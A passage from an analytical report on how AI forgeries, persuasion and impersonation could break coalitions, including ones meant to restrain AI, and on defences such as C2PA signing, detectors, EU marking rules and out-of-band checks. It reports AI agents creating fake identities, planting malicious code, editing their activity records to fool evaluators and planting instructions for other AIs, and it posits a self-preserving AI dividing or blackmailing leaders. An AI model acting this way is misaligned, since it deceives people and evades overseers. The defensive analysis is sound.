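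The motive also depends on how strong the AI is. Bengio and colleagues think a self-preserving AI might keep a bargain with people while it was too weak to defeat them. A much stronger one could ignore them whether or not they were united. Dividing a coalition makes most sense for an AI of intermediate strength, which could get its way against any one member but not against all of them together.

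### Convincing media and text

People already make convincing fakes with AI tools. The tools can also create false evidence for someone who isn't trying to deceive anybody. The Straits Times' *After Minneapolis shooting, social media became flooded with AI fabrications* describes the aftermath of a January 2026 shooting in which a masked US immigration agent killed a woman. One user asked the chatbot Grok to remove a masked officer's face covering, and Grok generated a realistic but fictitious face. A political campaigner posted AI images of the supposedly unmasked agent and asked for his name, and the post drew more than 1.3 million views. Similarly, a coalition partner who asked an AI tool to clean up a muffled recording might get words that nobody said.

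A forged recording is more useful to an attacker who can also argue for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and how much further the AI moved it.

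| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the policies and spent about eight hours preparing. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers who had raised money professionally increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

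The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

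Coalition leaders should be harder to persuade than these participants. They would be judging a colleague's honesty rather than a policy, and they could hear the other side from people they have known for years. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already trusts. The AI's effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. That would matter a great deal to a campaign that persuaded voters in spring for an autumn election, but it helps less when an ally might leave the coalition the same evening and be unable to return.

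### A different story for each faction

An attacker can use different suspicions against different members. It might tell the smaller parties that the leader plans to merge them into her own, and tell her own party that she has promised the best ministries to the smaller ones. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people run such operations, reports that susceptible social media users are now fairly easy to identify from their online behaviour.

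AI systems can treat people selectively too. Dassanayake and colleagues describe an experiment by Williams and others on language models trained with user feedback. The models encouraged harmful behaviour in vulnerable users to get good ratings, but behaved properly with everyone else. A coalition member who had seen only the good behaviour might reasonably dismiss a partner's complaint about the same system.

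It is less clear how much tailoring adds. The AI models in Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion experiments all followed the same instruction to supply information, and they still beat humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. Tailored stories may also contradict one another, a risk that a single public lie does not carry. Five partners form ten pairs. If each pair independently has a 10 percent chance of comparing stories on any given day, the chance that at least one pair does so is 65 percent on the first day and 96 percent within three days. Partners who distrust one another talk less, so the weakest coalitions would take longest to notice a contradiction.

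### Reaching leaders in private

The Slovak clip reached fact-checkers within hours because it was public. A recording sent to one party leader as a confidential favour might never reach them, and the accused colleague would not know she had anything to deny. Bengio and colleagues add that where power is concentrated, an AI would need to influence only the people at the top, who direct everyone else. They give the example of an AI offering a dictator technological or political advantages in return for help.

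Human attackers already use private channels. Musulan and colleagues cite the phishing attack on John Podesta, chair of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, which let outsiders publish his private messages. An AI with the same skills could read a coalition's correspondence before deciding whom to approach. It could also make a forged remark more convincing by referring to a real meeting.

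Private approaches can fail because some leaders are hard to persuade, and each one who refuses may warn the others. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI could reduce this risk by earning a person's trust before trying to manipulate them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI also has to get past the identity checks on many channels. In the AISI incident, an agent sent files and messages to real people, and a member of the public who suspected malicious code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

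### Many identities at once

One of AISI's agents was trying to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left.

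AISI ran the exercise 122 times and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse, and it could not tell how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people. Much larger groups are possible. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Built a Secret Chatroom, Plotted a Hack* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that more than 1,200 agents had communicated secretly. Hundreds of them coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

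The maintainer caught and rejected the malicious code despite the invented supporters. A party leader would have less to inspect in a recording than the maintainer had in the code, but she would also have little reason to care what unknown accounts thought of it. Fake identities could have more influence on what she expected other people to do than on whether she believed the recording. In the earlier example of a fake withdrawal, a supporter left her candidate once she thought more than a quarter of the others would believe the video. Several hundred invented party members announcing that they were leaving might push that supporter past this point, even if she never believed the video herself.

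### Has an AI system done this unprompted?

No news report seems to describe an AI system forging a recording of a political leader on its own initiative, though an incident database might include a case that the press missed. Most of the political deepfakes that made news in 2026 were ordinary campaigning by people. WAMC's *NY-21 candidate criticized for creating AI deepfake video* (2026) reports that in August a Republican candidate for Congress released a fake video of his Democratic opponent praising human trafficking, with text disclosing the manipulation. By October such advertisements were common enough that *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) treated them as a feature of the American campaign.

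The closest known case to an AI system smearing a coalition leader involved a written attack on a private citizen. In February 2026, an AI agent offered a small improvement to Matplotlib, a charting library for programmers (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the change. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person was posing as an AI. The operator, who remains anonymous, denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. The agent's published instructions were to have strong opinions and not to back down, but they did not include attacking anyone.

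A coalition that found a forgery might have similar odds of identifying who made it, and could do more damage by guessing. Partners who already suspect one another might blame a rival member before they blamed an AI. An AI attacker would gain from that mistake even if every partner knew the recording was fake.

### Protecting a useful leader, or itself

An AI could also help a leader falsely deny a genuine recording. If a leader who opposed strict controls on AI were caught on tape, a system that benefited from his position could spread doubt about the recording. Mubarak Ardol had to deny his recording himself, with a co-signatory who was also on the tape, whereas an AI could supply apparently independent sceptics and a long list of technical objections. It would also know that the leader had lied, and could use that knowledge to control him.

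Evidence of an AI's own misconduct may be especially easy to dispute because so much of it is text, such as chat transcripts and activity logs. In experiments, Schiff and colleagues found that false denials worked better against written reports than against video. There is also reason to doubt such records, because METR found that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had developed ways to alter their activity records to fool an automated OpenAI evaluation system. A developer or government that wanted to keep using a system could cite that finding to claim that someone had doctored the evidence against the system.

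The best answer is a second record that the suspect did not write. AISI discovered its incident through security monitoring, which detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and not through an agent's report of what it had done. GitHub, where the agent had created its fake identities, separately confirmed that some of the actions broke its rules. Anyone who called the incident a fabrication would have to explain why the two organisations' accounts agreed.

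### AI tools as judges of authenticity

People increasingly ask AI tools whether a recording is real, as some of Ardol's critics did in Sudan. This creates a conflict of interest when the suspect is an AI, because the tool might be the suspect system or another copy of it. Even a separate tool could be compromised, since one of AISI's agents tried to plant instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems would read and follow them. Dassanayake and colleagues note that some models have deliberately done badly on tests, so a good test record doesn't prove that a tool is honest.

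Even a small chance that the attacker controls a deepfake detector makes its results considerably less reliable. Suppose an ally thinks a damaging recording is as likely to be fake as real, and a detector wrongly passes 10 percent of fakes and correctly passes 95 percent of genuine recordings. If the detector passes this recording, the chance that it is fake falls to about 10 percent. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the attacker controls the detector and makes it pass anything that hurts the leader, the chance that the recording is fake falls only to 23 percent.

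If the detector calls the recording fake, the ally should still be 95 percent sure that it is, even if the attacker might have compromised the detector, because a detector under the attacker's control would have passed the recording. Allies can therefore give more weight to a verdict that goes against the suspect's interest. A patient attacker could exploit this rule by letting the detector expose a few unimportant fakes, so that people trust it when it passes an important one.

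Several tools built on the same model may share the same loyalties and weaknesses, so their agreement should count as little more than one opinion. Refusing all AI help would also be risky, because people are bad at judging cloned voices by ear. AISI combined automated scanning of its transcripts with manual analysis by experts. Bengio and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal for a "Scientist AI" trained to explain evidence and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system would have less reason to lie, but allies would still need a way to confirm that developers had built one.

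### Reasons to doubt the threat

Human states and parties already have most of these powers. Musulan and colleagues cite an estimate, probably too low, that private companies earned about $60 million from political manipulation contracts between 2009 and 2020. *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (gen-ai.news, August 2026) relays NewsGuard's finding that fakes of two legislators drew about 130,000 views in two weeks. In October 2025, somebody cloned the voice of the British member of parliament George Freeman to announce that he had joined a rival party, as Luck reports in *Democracy in the age of deepfakes*. An AI attacker would make such operations cheaper and more persistent.

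These methods also didn't work reliably for the people who used them. Viktor Orbán's party lost heavily after spreading large numbers of AI videos in Hungary, and nobody has shown that a fake decided the Slovak or Turkish election. An AI that studied those cases might conclude that forging recordings wasn't worth the effort.

An AI attacker might do better with a true secret than with a forgery. Dassanayake and colleagues describe how an AI could learn something compromising about an employee and use it as blackmail. Fact-checkers can't refute a true secret. A coalition can also replace a leader ruined by a smear, but a blackmailed leader stays in place, where she can delay a decision or insist on a condition she knows her partners will reject. Forgery becomes more attractive when the leader has no damaging secret or the attacker can't find it.

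Exposure could also strengthen the coalition by giving it clear proof of a common opponent. *OpenAI’s Rogue AI Hack Urgently Needs Federal Investigation, AI Safety Researchers Warn* (Wright, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, a group of AI safety and policy researchers wrote jointly to the US president and senior officials to demand an investigation. But signing a letter is much easier than giving up a profitable or militarily useful technology on the word of a rival. Wright also writes that governments usually respond to such alarms with "not much at all".

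These objections apply more to a sudden, decisive deepfake than to slow manipulation in private. The national cases provide little evidence about private manipulation, because investigators found only the recordings that became public.

### Where elections are a poor guide

A fake that appears two days before an election can do its damage before anyone corrects it. A coalition to restrain an AI would have no fixed deadline like this, so its members would often have time to investigate, and could postpone a signing or a shutdown while they did. But the attacker would have more time as well. Opposition parties have to stay together until the polls close, while states that had agreed to limit AI would have to stay together for years, and a single successful attack in that time might be enough to break them up.

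The coalition's members might also be rival states or companies. Parties in an election alliance usually all lose if their candidate does, but a state that abandoned an agreement on AI might gain by moving ahead of the others. It could welcome a forged recording as an excuse to leave, even if it didn't believe the recording was real. A state's intelligence services may be able to identify a fake, but they are often unwilling to reveal how they know, and a rival has little reason to accept their word. States also have no shared electoral commission or national broadcaster to announce the facts to all of them at once.

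The largest difference is that the attacker might run the coalition's own communication tools. Turkey's government dominated television, but it did not write the opposition leaders' messages to one another. Officials who use AI to translate calls, summarise meetings and draft replies could be relying on the system they are trying to restrain, or on one it has compromised. That system could mislead the other side without cloning anyone's voice, for example by translating a minister's "we would find that difficult" as "we refuse". The other side would hear her real voice, see her real face and believe she had ended the talks. Allies would have to protect their ordinary conversations as well as check suspicious recordings.

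## Signed recordings, watermarks and detectors

People can attach evidence of origin to a recording when they make it, instead of arguing about its authenticity after a forgery appears. This evidence, called provenance, is a verifiable record of where a media file came from and how people or programs changed it. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which formed to give creators, publishers and audiences an open way to verify the history of digital content. Audiences see its records under the name Content Credentials.

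The system suits a speech that a leader wants people to see, but it helps much less with a secretly recorded phone call, whether real or forged.

### How a camera signs a speech

Suppose a coalition leader's party films her twenty-minute speech with a camera that follows the standard. The camera computes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. The hash stays the same as long as the file does, but changing even one frame produces a completely different hash.

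The camera also records facts about the file, which the standard calls assertions, such as the time, the device and whether the video is a new recording. It puts the hash of the video and the hashes of the assertions into one record, the claim, and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Making the signature requires that key, but anyone can check it with a matching public key. The camera stores the assertions, claim and signature together in the video file as a manifest.

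To check a video, a viewer's software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest. If the two differ, someone has altered the video. The software uses the public key to check that nobody has altered the manifest either. Then it reads the certificate, a document in which an outside authority states who holds the key, and checks that the authority is on its trust list of accepted issuers. Without the certificate and the list, a forger could create a new pair of keys, name them after a national broadcaster and use them to sign a fake video.

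A speech may still matter years after the certificate used to sign its recording expires. In C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a trusted time-stamp solves this problem by showing that the recording was signed while the certificate was valid. C2PA's specifications define how to create and verify the records but not how to implement them in practice (C2PA, 2025), so one app might display a record prominently while another hides it in a menu.

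### From the speech to a stripped clip

The leader's press officer now opens the speech in an editing program, cuts out forty seconds, adds the party's logo and exports the clip. C2PA recommends adding a new manifest at significant moments like this one but not after every small change, since signing takes computing time. The new manifest contains the hash of the clip, a list of the edits and a copy of the camera's manifest. The editing program signs the new manifest with its own key.

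The viewer can verify that this program signed this clip and that the camera's manifest is intact. But the camera's hash covers the whole twenty minutes, so she can't use it to check a forty-second clip. She has to trust the program's record that it opened the camera's file, or find the full speech and compare. Someone in India's 2024 campaign reversed the meaning of a minister's speech just by cutting it, so a party that signs its clips should also keep the full signed speeches online.

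Next, a supporter posts the clip on a platform that compresses the video and discards everything attached to it, including the manifest. Darapaneni and colleagues report that WhatsApp strips this data by default.

| Version | What it carries | What a viewer can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Full speech | The camera's manifest | The camera's key signed exactly this file |
| Forty-second clip | The program's manifest, with the camera's inside it | The program's key signed exactly this clip and this list of edits |
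| Stripped copy | No manifest | Nothing from a signature, unless software can recover the lost record |

The stripped copy is genuine, but it looks just like a file that nobody signed. An opponent can cause this deliberately by deleting the manifest.

### Recovering a lost record

A watermark can reconnect the copy with its manifest. It is a pattern in the picture or sound that people don't notice but software can read, and it often survives compression because it is part of the content. If the editing program embeds an identification number in a watermark, a viewer's software can read the number from the stripped copy and look up the manifest in a database.

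A stored fingerprint does the same job without changing the clip. The party saves a compact description of how the clip looks and sounds, and the software searches for a close match. A hash wouldn't work for this because compressing the clip changes the hash completely. imgkey, a guide to the standard by unnamed authors, recommends using an exact hash together with a watermark or fingerprint because each covers cases the other can't.

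A fingerprint that still matches after compression may also match after a small forgery, such as one altered word. A viewer who recovers a manifest should therefore compare her copy with the original clip instead of assuming that the signature covers it. Somebody also has to run the database, and a government that wanted to cast doubt on an opposition leader's genuine speeches could block access to it.

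AI companies more often watermark what their systems generate. A watermark might have helped in Sudan, where Obai Alsadig's recording spread without his statement that it was AI-made. A missing watermark proves little, because a forger can use software that doesn't add one.

The presence of an AI watermark can mislead too. A guilty leader's aide could run a genuine recording through an AI tool that changes it slightly and watermarks the result, then circulate the marked copy as proof that the whole recording was synthetic. The leader's critics would need an earlier, unmarked copy to expose the trick.

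### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular private key signed this exact file. It does not prove that the recorded scene was honest, because a camera will also sign a recording of a speech full of lies. C2PA is not designed to judge whether content is good or bad.

Without breaking any cryptography, a forger can play a deepfake on a high-quality screen and film it with a camera that signs its recordings. The signature is valid because the camera did record those images at that time. A depth sensor might reveal that the camera was pointing at a flat surface, but fake audio is harder to catch. The forger can play two cloned voices through loudspeakers in a quiet room and record them on a phone that signs audio. Forgers could use these methods to produce signed fakes if people came to expect signatures on secret recordings.

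A stolen key is more dangerous because the thief can sign forgeries in the owner's name. The certificate authority can cancel the certificate once the owner discovers the theft. Recordings with trusted time-stamps from before the theft remain useful as evidence, but any forgery signed between the theft and its discovery will look genuine for a while. A leader embarrassed by a signed recording could also falsely claim that someone had stolen her party's key. This would be an ordinary false denial, but it is easier to investigate than a claim of voice cloning because she would have to explain when she learned of the theft and whom she told.

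A camera's signature also doesn't show whether the speaker approves of the video. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* describes an addition to the standard that lets a named person endorse a file with a separate credential. Viewers can then assess that endorsement separately from the signature made by the device or program. For a coalition leader, the endorsement may be more useful than the camera's record, because her allies mainly want to know whether she stands by the words.

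The trust list gives power to whoever maintains it. According to imgkey, C2PA's members have discussed what to do if a national government insists on an authority that certifies only the journalists it licenses. The issue has not yet caused a public crisis. Where a government harasses the opposition, such an authority could give valid signatures to state television but not to opposition media.

### Signatures can expose people

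The police may learn from a signed video of a protest when and where somebody filmed it and with what device. The standard does not require a person's name, but if a camera signs every file with the same key, investigators could match an anonymous video with one that the camera's owner had posted under her own name.

WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with people who film abuses, raised a similar objection to a draft of the EU's code on marking AI content. It argued that data protection law was not enough, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata. An optional part of the final code encourages companies to leave out privacy-sensitive information. The code covers only AI-generated and AI-manipulated content, so it does not protect someone who signs an ordinary camera recording.

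A whistleblower can reduce the risk by showing the original signed file to a newspaper journalist. The journalist checks it, removes the manifest and publishes the recording under the newspaper's signature, so readers have to trust the newspaper.

### Cameras and platforms

In slides from August 2024, C2PA (2024) listed the camera makers Leica, Sony and Nikon among its adopters, along with Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, TikTok, Meta, LinkedIn and OpenAI. But a company can adopt the standard for only one camera or one kind of file, and Darapaneni and colleagues still rated coverage as low in 2026. Phones matter most to a coalition because volunteers and journalists use them to film rallies and polling stations, so signed recordings can't become normal if only a few professional cameras produce them.

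Platforms mostly use the technology to find AI content. TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos using Content Credentials, watermarks, detectors and creators' own disclosures (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*). That total does not show how many videos had a valid signature. Meta adds an "AI Info" label when it detects a standard signal or a user discloses the use of AI. These labels warn viewers about synthetic videos, but a leader who signs her speeches wants viewers to see that a video is genuine.

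### A smear that nobody expects to be signed

Signing helps most against forgeries of statements a leader would normally make in public. If Catherine Connolly had signed all her campaign videos, the absence of her signature from the fake announcement of her withdrawal would have been a useful warning. The fake imitated an RTÉ news bulletin, so the absence of RTÉ's signature would have been a warning too. Both warnings would have worked only on a platform that preserved and displayed signatures.

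The forged call between Michal Šimečka and Monika Tódová was presented as a secret recording. A person who secretly records a politician has good reasons not to sign the file, so Slovak voters could have inferred almost nothing from a missing signature. Even if Šimečka had signed every speech he ever gave, the forgery would have been just as convincing. A signed denial would have proved that it came from him, which nobody doubted.

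An attacker can therefore avoid the defence by choosing a private setting, which also suits the insults and broken promises that divide allies.

Signing recordings of private meetings would help only if all the participants agreed to be recorded. A complete signed recording could disprove an altered version of the same conversation, but not a forged conversation that supposedly happened elsewhere. It would also give a real leaker better material.

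### When most genuine recordings are signed

A missing signature becomes more informative as signing becomes more common. Darapaneni and colleagues express this as a formula for the chance that an unsigned political recording is genuine after it has passed a fake-detector:

chance that it is genuine = G / (G + F)

G = (1 − s)(1 − c)(1 − a)

F = s(1 − d)

Here s is the share of recordings that are synthetic, and c is the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature. The detector catches a share d of the fakes and wrongly flags a share a of the genuine recordings. G counts the unsigned genuine recordings that pass the detector, and F counts the fakes that pass. The model assumes no fake can carry a valid signature.

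If 300 of 1,000 recordings are synthetic, a detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings will pass 30 fakes. If nobody signs recordings, it will also pass 665 genuine ones, so a recording that passes is 96 percent likely to be genuine. If people sign 90 percent of genuine recordings, only 70 genuine ones are unsigned, and about 67 of those pass. An unsigned recording that passes is then only 69 percent likely to be genuine. The table applies the formula to other levels of signing and to a weaker detector.

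| Genuine recordings that carry a signature | Chance that an unsigned one is genuine, if the detector catches 90% of fakes | The same chance, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 88% |
| 50% | 92% | 79% |
| 90% | 69% | 42% |
| 99% | 18% | 7% |

The number of fakes stays the same in each column. Unsigned recordings become less credible because the genuine ones have left the group.

Darapaneni and colleagues regard this as how provenance is supposed to work. A politician gets no liar's dividend from a signed recording and a larger one from an unsigned recording, which gives everyone a reason to sign. But the dividend on signed recordings is zero only if no fake carries a valid signature. If forgers got valid signatures for 5 percent of the fakes by filming screens or stealing keys, there would be 15 signed fakes alongside the 630 signed genuine recordings, and a signed recording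 would be about 98 percent likely to be genuine. That is still strong evidence, but a determined liar could still claim that a signed recording was fake.

The formula is less suitable for a whistleblower's recording because it averages over all political recordings. Press offices may sign nearly everything they publish, while people who record in secret sign almost nothing. An ally who applies the 90 percent figure to a secret recording will wrongly distrust it for being unsigned.

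The distrustful ally from the earlier example was 80 percent sure of the leader's guilt after hearing a recording. Suppose that fakes are never signed, and he learns that this recording is unsigned. His confidence should now depend on how often genuine secret recordings are signed. If he assumes that 90 percent are, it should fall to 29 percent. If he correctly assumes that only 5 percent are, it should fall only to 79 percent.

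A guilty leader would encourage the mistake of treating unsigned recordings as fake. She could point out that her party signs everything and ask why her accuser's recording has no signature. That sounds reasonable to someone who has learned to look for Content Credentials, and it could make a genuine leak easier to dismiss than before signing became common. Public guidance could reduce the risk by encouraging people to ask whether a recording of this kind would normally be signed.

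Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that most voters do not update their beliefs as the formula assumes. In that case, the main harm may be that people feel free to disbelieve genuine evidence.

### Software detectors

When a recording has no signature, an investigator can look for traces of AI in the file. Most detectors are programs trained on many genuine and synthetic recordings, and they can be accurate on material that resembles their training data. The software that classified Hemedti's 2023 message as authentic did well in its developer's tests, but those tests left out several types of generator.

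New generators make fakes harder to detect because they leave different traces. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, cites evidence that detectors trained on an older family of image generators do worse on fakes from diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in steps. A detector's published score can therefore become outdated when forgers change tools.

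Detectors also make mistakes on poor-quality footage. Darapaneni and colleagues warn about false alarms on genuine footage that is dark, compressed or repeatedly converted, which is the kind a phone at a rally produces. Compression can erase the fine details that reveal a fake, and it can add distortions that look artificial. Experts can avoid some of these errors by examining the frequencies in a file, but they can't examine everything on a platform.

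Detectors are probably less reliable for less-studied languages. Like voice-cloning systems, they have to be trained on recordings, and few exist for Sudanese dialects. A detector trained mostly on English might flag real speech in an unfamiliar accent as fake, or it might miss a fake in that accent. A Sudanese or Slovak fact-checker cannot tell which mistake to expect from an error rate measured on English speech.

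Even an accurate detector gives many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose an electoral commission checks 10,000 recordings, of which 100 are fake, with the detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings. The detector flags 90 fakes and 495 genuine recordings, so a flagged recording has only a 15 percent chance of being fake. The last column of the table assumes that poor sound or an unfamiliar language lowers the catch rate to 70 percent and raises the false alarm rate to 15 percent. All the error rates are illustrative.

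| Fakes among the recordings checked | A flagged recording is fake: good conditions | A flagged recording is fake: poor conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 5% |
| 10% | 67% | 34% |
| 30% | 89% | 67% |

The commission could still use the detector to narrow 10,000 files to 585 for experts to examine, but it should not publish the flags as verdicts. Before interpreting the result for a single disputed recording, the commission has to estimate how likely the recording is to be fake, based on who released it and how plausible its contents are.

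A guilty leader can use a detector's false alarm to deny a genuine recording. If he submits the recording to ten detectors, each with an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging it as fake, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will flag it. With a 15 percent error rate, the chance is 80 percent. His odds would be somewhat lower in practice because real detectors often make the same mistakes. But he can publish only the result that helps him, so allies should ask which detectors he tried.

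Some forensic evidence can support an unsigned secret recording without identifying who made it. Microphones near mains electricity may pick up a faint hum, whose frequency drifts slightly as demand on the power grid changes. Hatami and colleagues describe how investigators can use this drift to check when and where a recording was made. The method needs about 15 to 20 seconds of signal, and the Slovak clip is much longer than that. It won't work if the microphone picked up no hum or if compression removed it. A forger with records of the grid's frequency might also add a convincing hum to a fake.

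### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, which supply AI systems, to add machine-readable marks to synthetic audio, images, video and text. Deployers, which use those systems, must tell people when they publish a deepfake. The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) explains that a provider's hidden mark does not excuse the deployer from adding a label that people can notice, and that this label must be audible for audio-only content.

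The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, two weeks after the European Commission announced guidance on interpreting them in *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that this transition has ended, so the marking duty covers both old and new systems. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

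Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published on 10 June 2026. According to Reed Smith, another law firm, the Commission and the EU's AI Board judged the code adequate on 8 and 9 July. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) stresses that the code is voluntary but the duties in Article 50 are binding. A company that doesn't follow the code has to show that its own methods are good enough.

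Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, concluded that no single marking technique was sufficient in most cases. Providers that sign the code therefore agree to use both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark on audio, images and video. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's requirements for signed metadata, although the code does not name it.

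Providers that follow the code must also offer a way to detect their marks, free for fact-checkers and journalists. By 2 February 2027, their watermark detectors must work together, so that fact-checkers do not have to try each company's detector separately. The code makes forensic detection of content whose marks have been removed optional because, as Paul Weiss reports, the available tools do not yet meet the law's quality requirements.

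About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the providers, along with the voice-cloning company Resemble.ai. The list does not include xAI, whose chatbot Grok generated a made-up face for the masked agent in Minneapolis. Companies can still join, and the binding duties apply whether or not they sign. No political party seems to have signed the section for deployers.

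The rules would have affected the earlier cases unevenly. A political aide who used AI at work today to make a video like Balázs Orbán's fake of Péter Magyar would probably have to label it. Hamit notes that the law doesn't cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. If the fake Connolly bulletin was one person's joke, its maker might have had no duty to label it. The company that supplied the AI tool, however, would now have to mark its output. Peter Marček would probably not count as a deployer either, because he reposted the Slovak clip and did not use an AI system to make it. Even where the labelling rule applies, an anonymous forger who expects to escape the police has little reason to obey it.

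According to Darapaneni and colleagues, India's February 2026 rules require platforms to label synthetic content prominently, embed permanent provenance markers and prevent users from removing the markers. Political parties can also accept voluntary restrictions. Krekó and colleagues report that parties in Italy signed a code of conduct on deepfakes in campaigns, which the organisation Facta had proposed.

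## How allies can check with one another before they react

In June 2025 someone posed as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in private messages to people who might expect to hear from him. Platform labels and fact-checkers could not help the recipients, because nobody else could see the messages. Allied leaders have the same problem whenever another leader in the alliance seems to call or write with important news.

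CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes the cable about the incident. In the middle of the month, the impostor opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov". The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and sent one a text invitation to talk on Signal. According to the cable, the impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts.

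Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* (2025) also reports the five targets and the artificial voice. Lee (2025), in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, describes the member of Congress as a senator and quotes an unnamed official who called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". None of these reports explains how the recipients recognised the hoax. The display name should not have reassured them, since a Signal user can type anything there, including what looks like a government email address.

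### Checking who sent a message

An out-of-band check confirms a message through a second channel, agreed in advance, that an impostor would not control. Suppose a party leader receives a voice message in which the coalition's candidate says she is withdrawing. He calls the number she gave him in person months earlier instead of replying. This defeats a cloned voice, a lookalike account and a faked caller number, because none of them lets an impostor answer her phone.

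The check fails if the message itself supplies the second channel. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes impostors who chat briefly about a subject the victim knows well and almost immediately ask to move to an encrypted app. The victim is still talking to the impostor there, even though the app may feel more secure. The check also fails when the candidate can't answer, and an attacker who knows her schedule can send the message while she is on a plane. Each leader could name a deputy to answer at such times, though this gives an attacker one more person to try to deceive or bribe.

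The FBI also recommends that families agree on a secret word, since a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. A coalition has to be more careful about who knows the word, because if five leaders share one, any of them can impersonate another or leak it to an outsider without being identified. A separate word for each pair of leaders would limit the damage from a leak. The person who receives a call should ask for the word and never offer it. Otherwise an impostor could phone the candidate first, get the word from her, and use it on her allies.

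The messaging app Signal gives each pair of users a number calculated from both their encryption keys. Two leaders can compare this number on their phones when they meet. If it matches, nobody between them is reading or altering their messages. An impostor who copies a leader's name and photograph will have a different number. But the number also changes when someone reinstalls the app or replaces a phone without transferring the account, so people may learn to ignore the warning that it has changed.

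Comparing keys does not protect an account that its owner has been tricked into sharing. According to the FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), Russian intelligence officers took over accounts without breaking the apps' encryption. They posed as the app's support staff and asked for verification codes, PINs or the recovery key to a user's backups. With that key they could read old private and group messages. An attacker who did this to one coalition leader would find any code word the leaders had typed to one another. An intruder can also link an extra device to a Signal account without changing the number that the leaders compared. Leaders should therefore exchange code words in person and confirm a Signal message by some means other than Signal.

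Leaders can require a digital signature on any announcement that would change the coalition. They could exchange public keys when they form the alliance and agree that no withdrawal or new pact counts until the leader concerned has signed it. A missing signature would then be strong evidence of forgery. The rule would not stop an aide from signing a fake resignation with a leader's borrowed key.

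The hardest check to defeat is for the leader to appear in person before witnesses from several member parties who already know her. They can ask her unexpected questions, and a stolen phone or key won't help an impostor answer them face to face. A video call is weaker because software can change a person's face and voice as they speak. For someone like Hemedti, whom an enemy might bomb, each ally could send one representative to a place disclosed at the last minute, although any of them could betray him. A meeting also can't establish what a leader said in private at an earlier date.

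### Official channels

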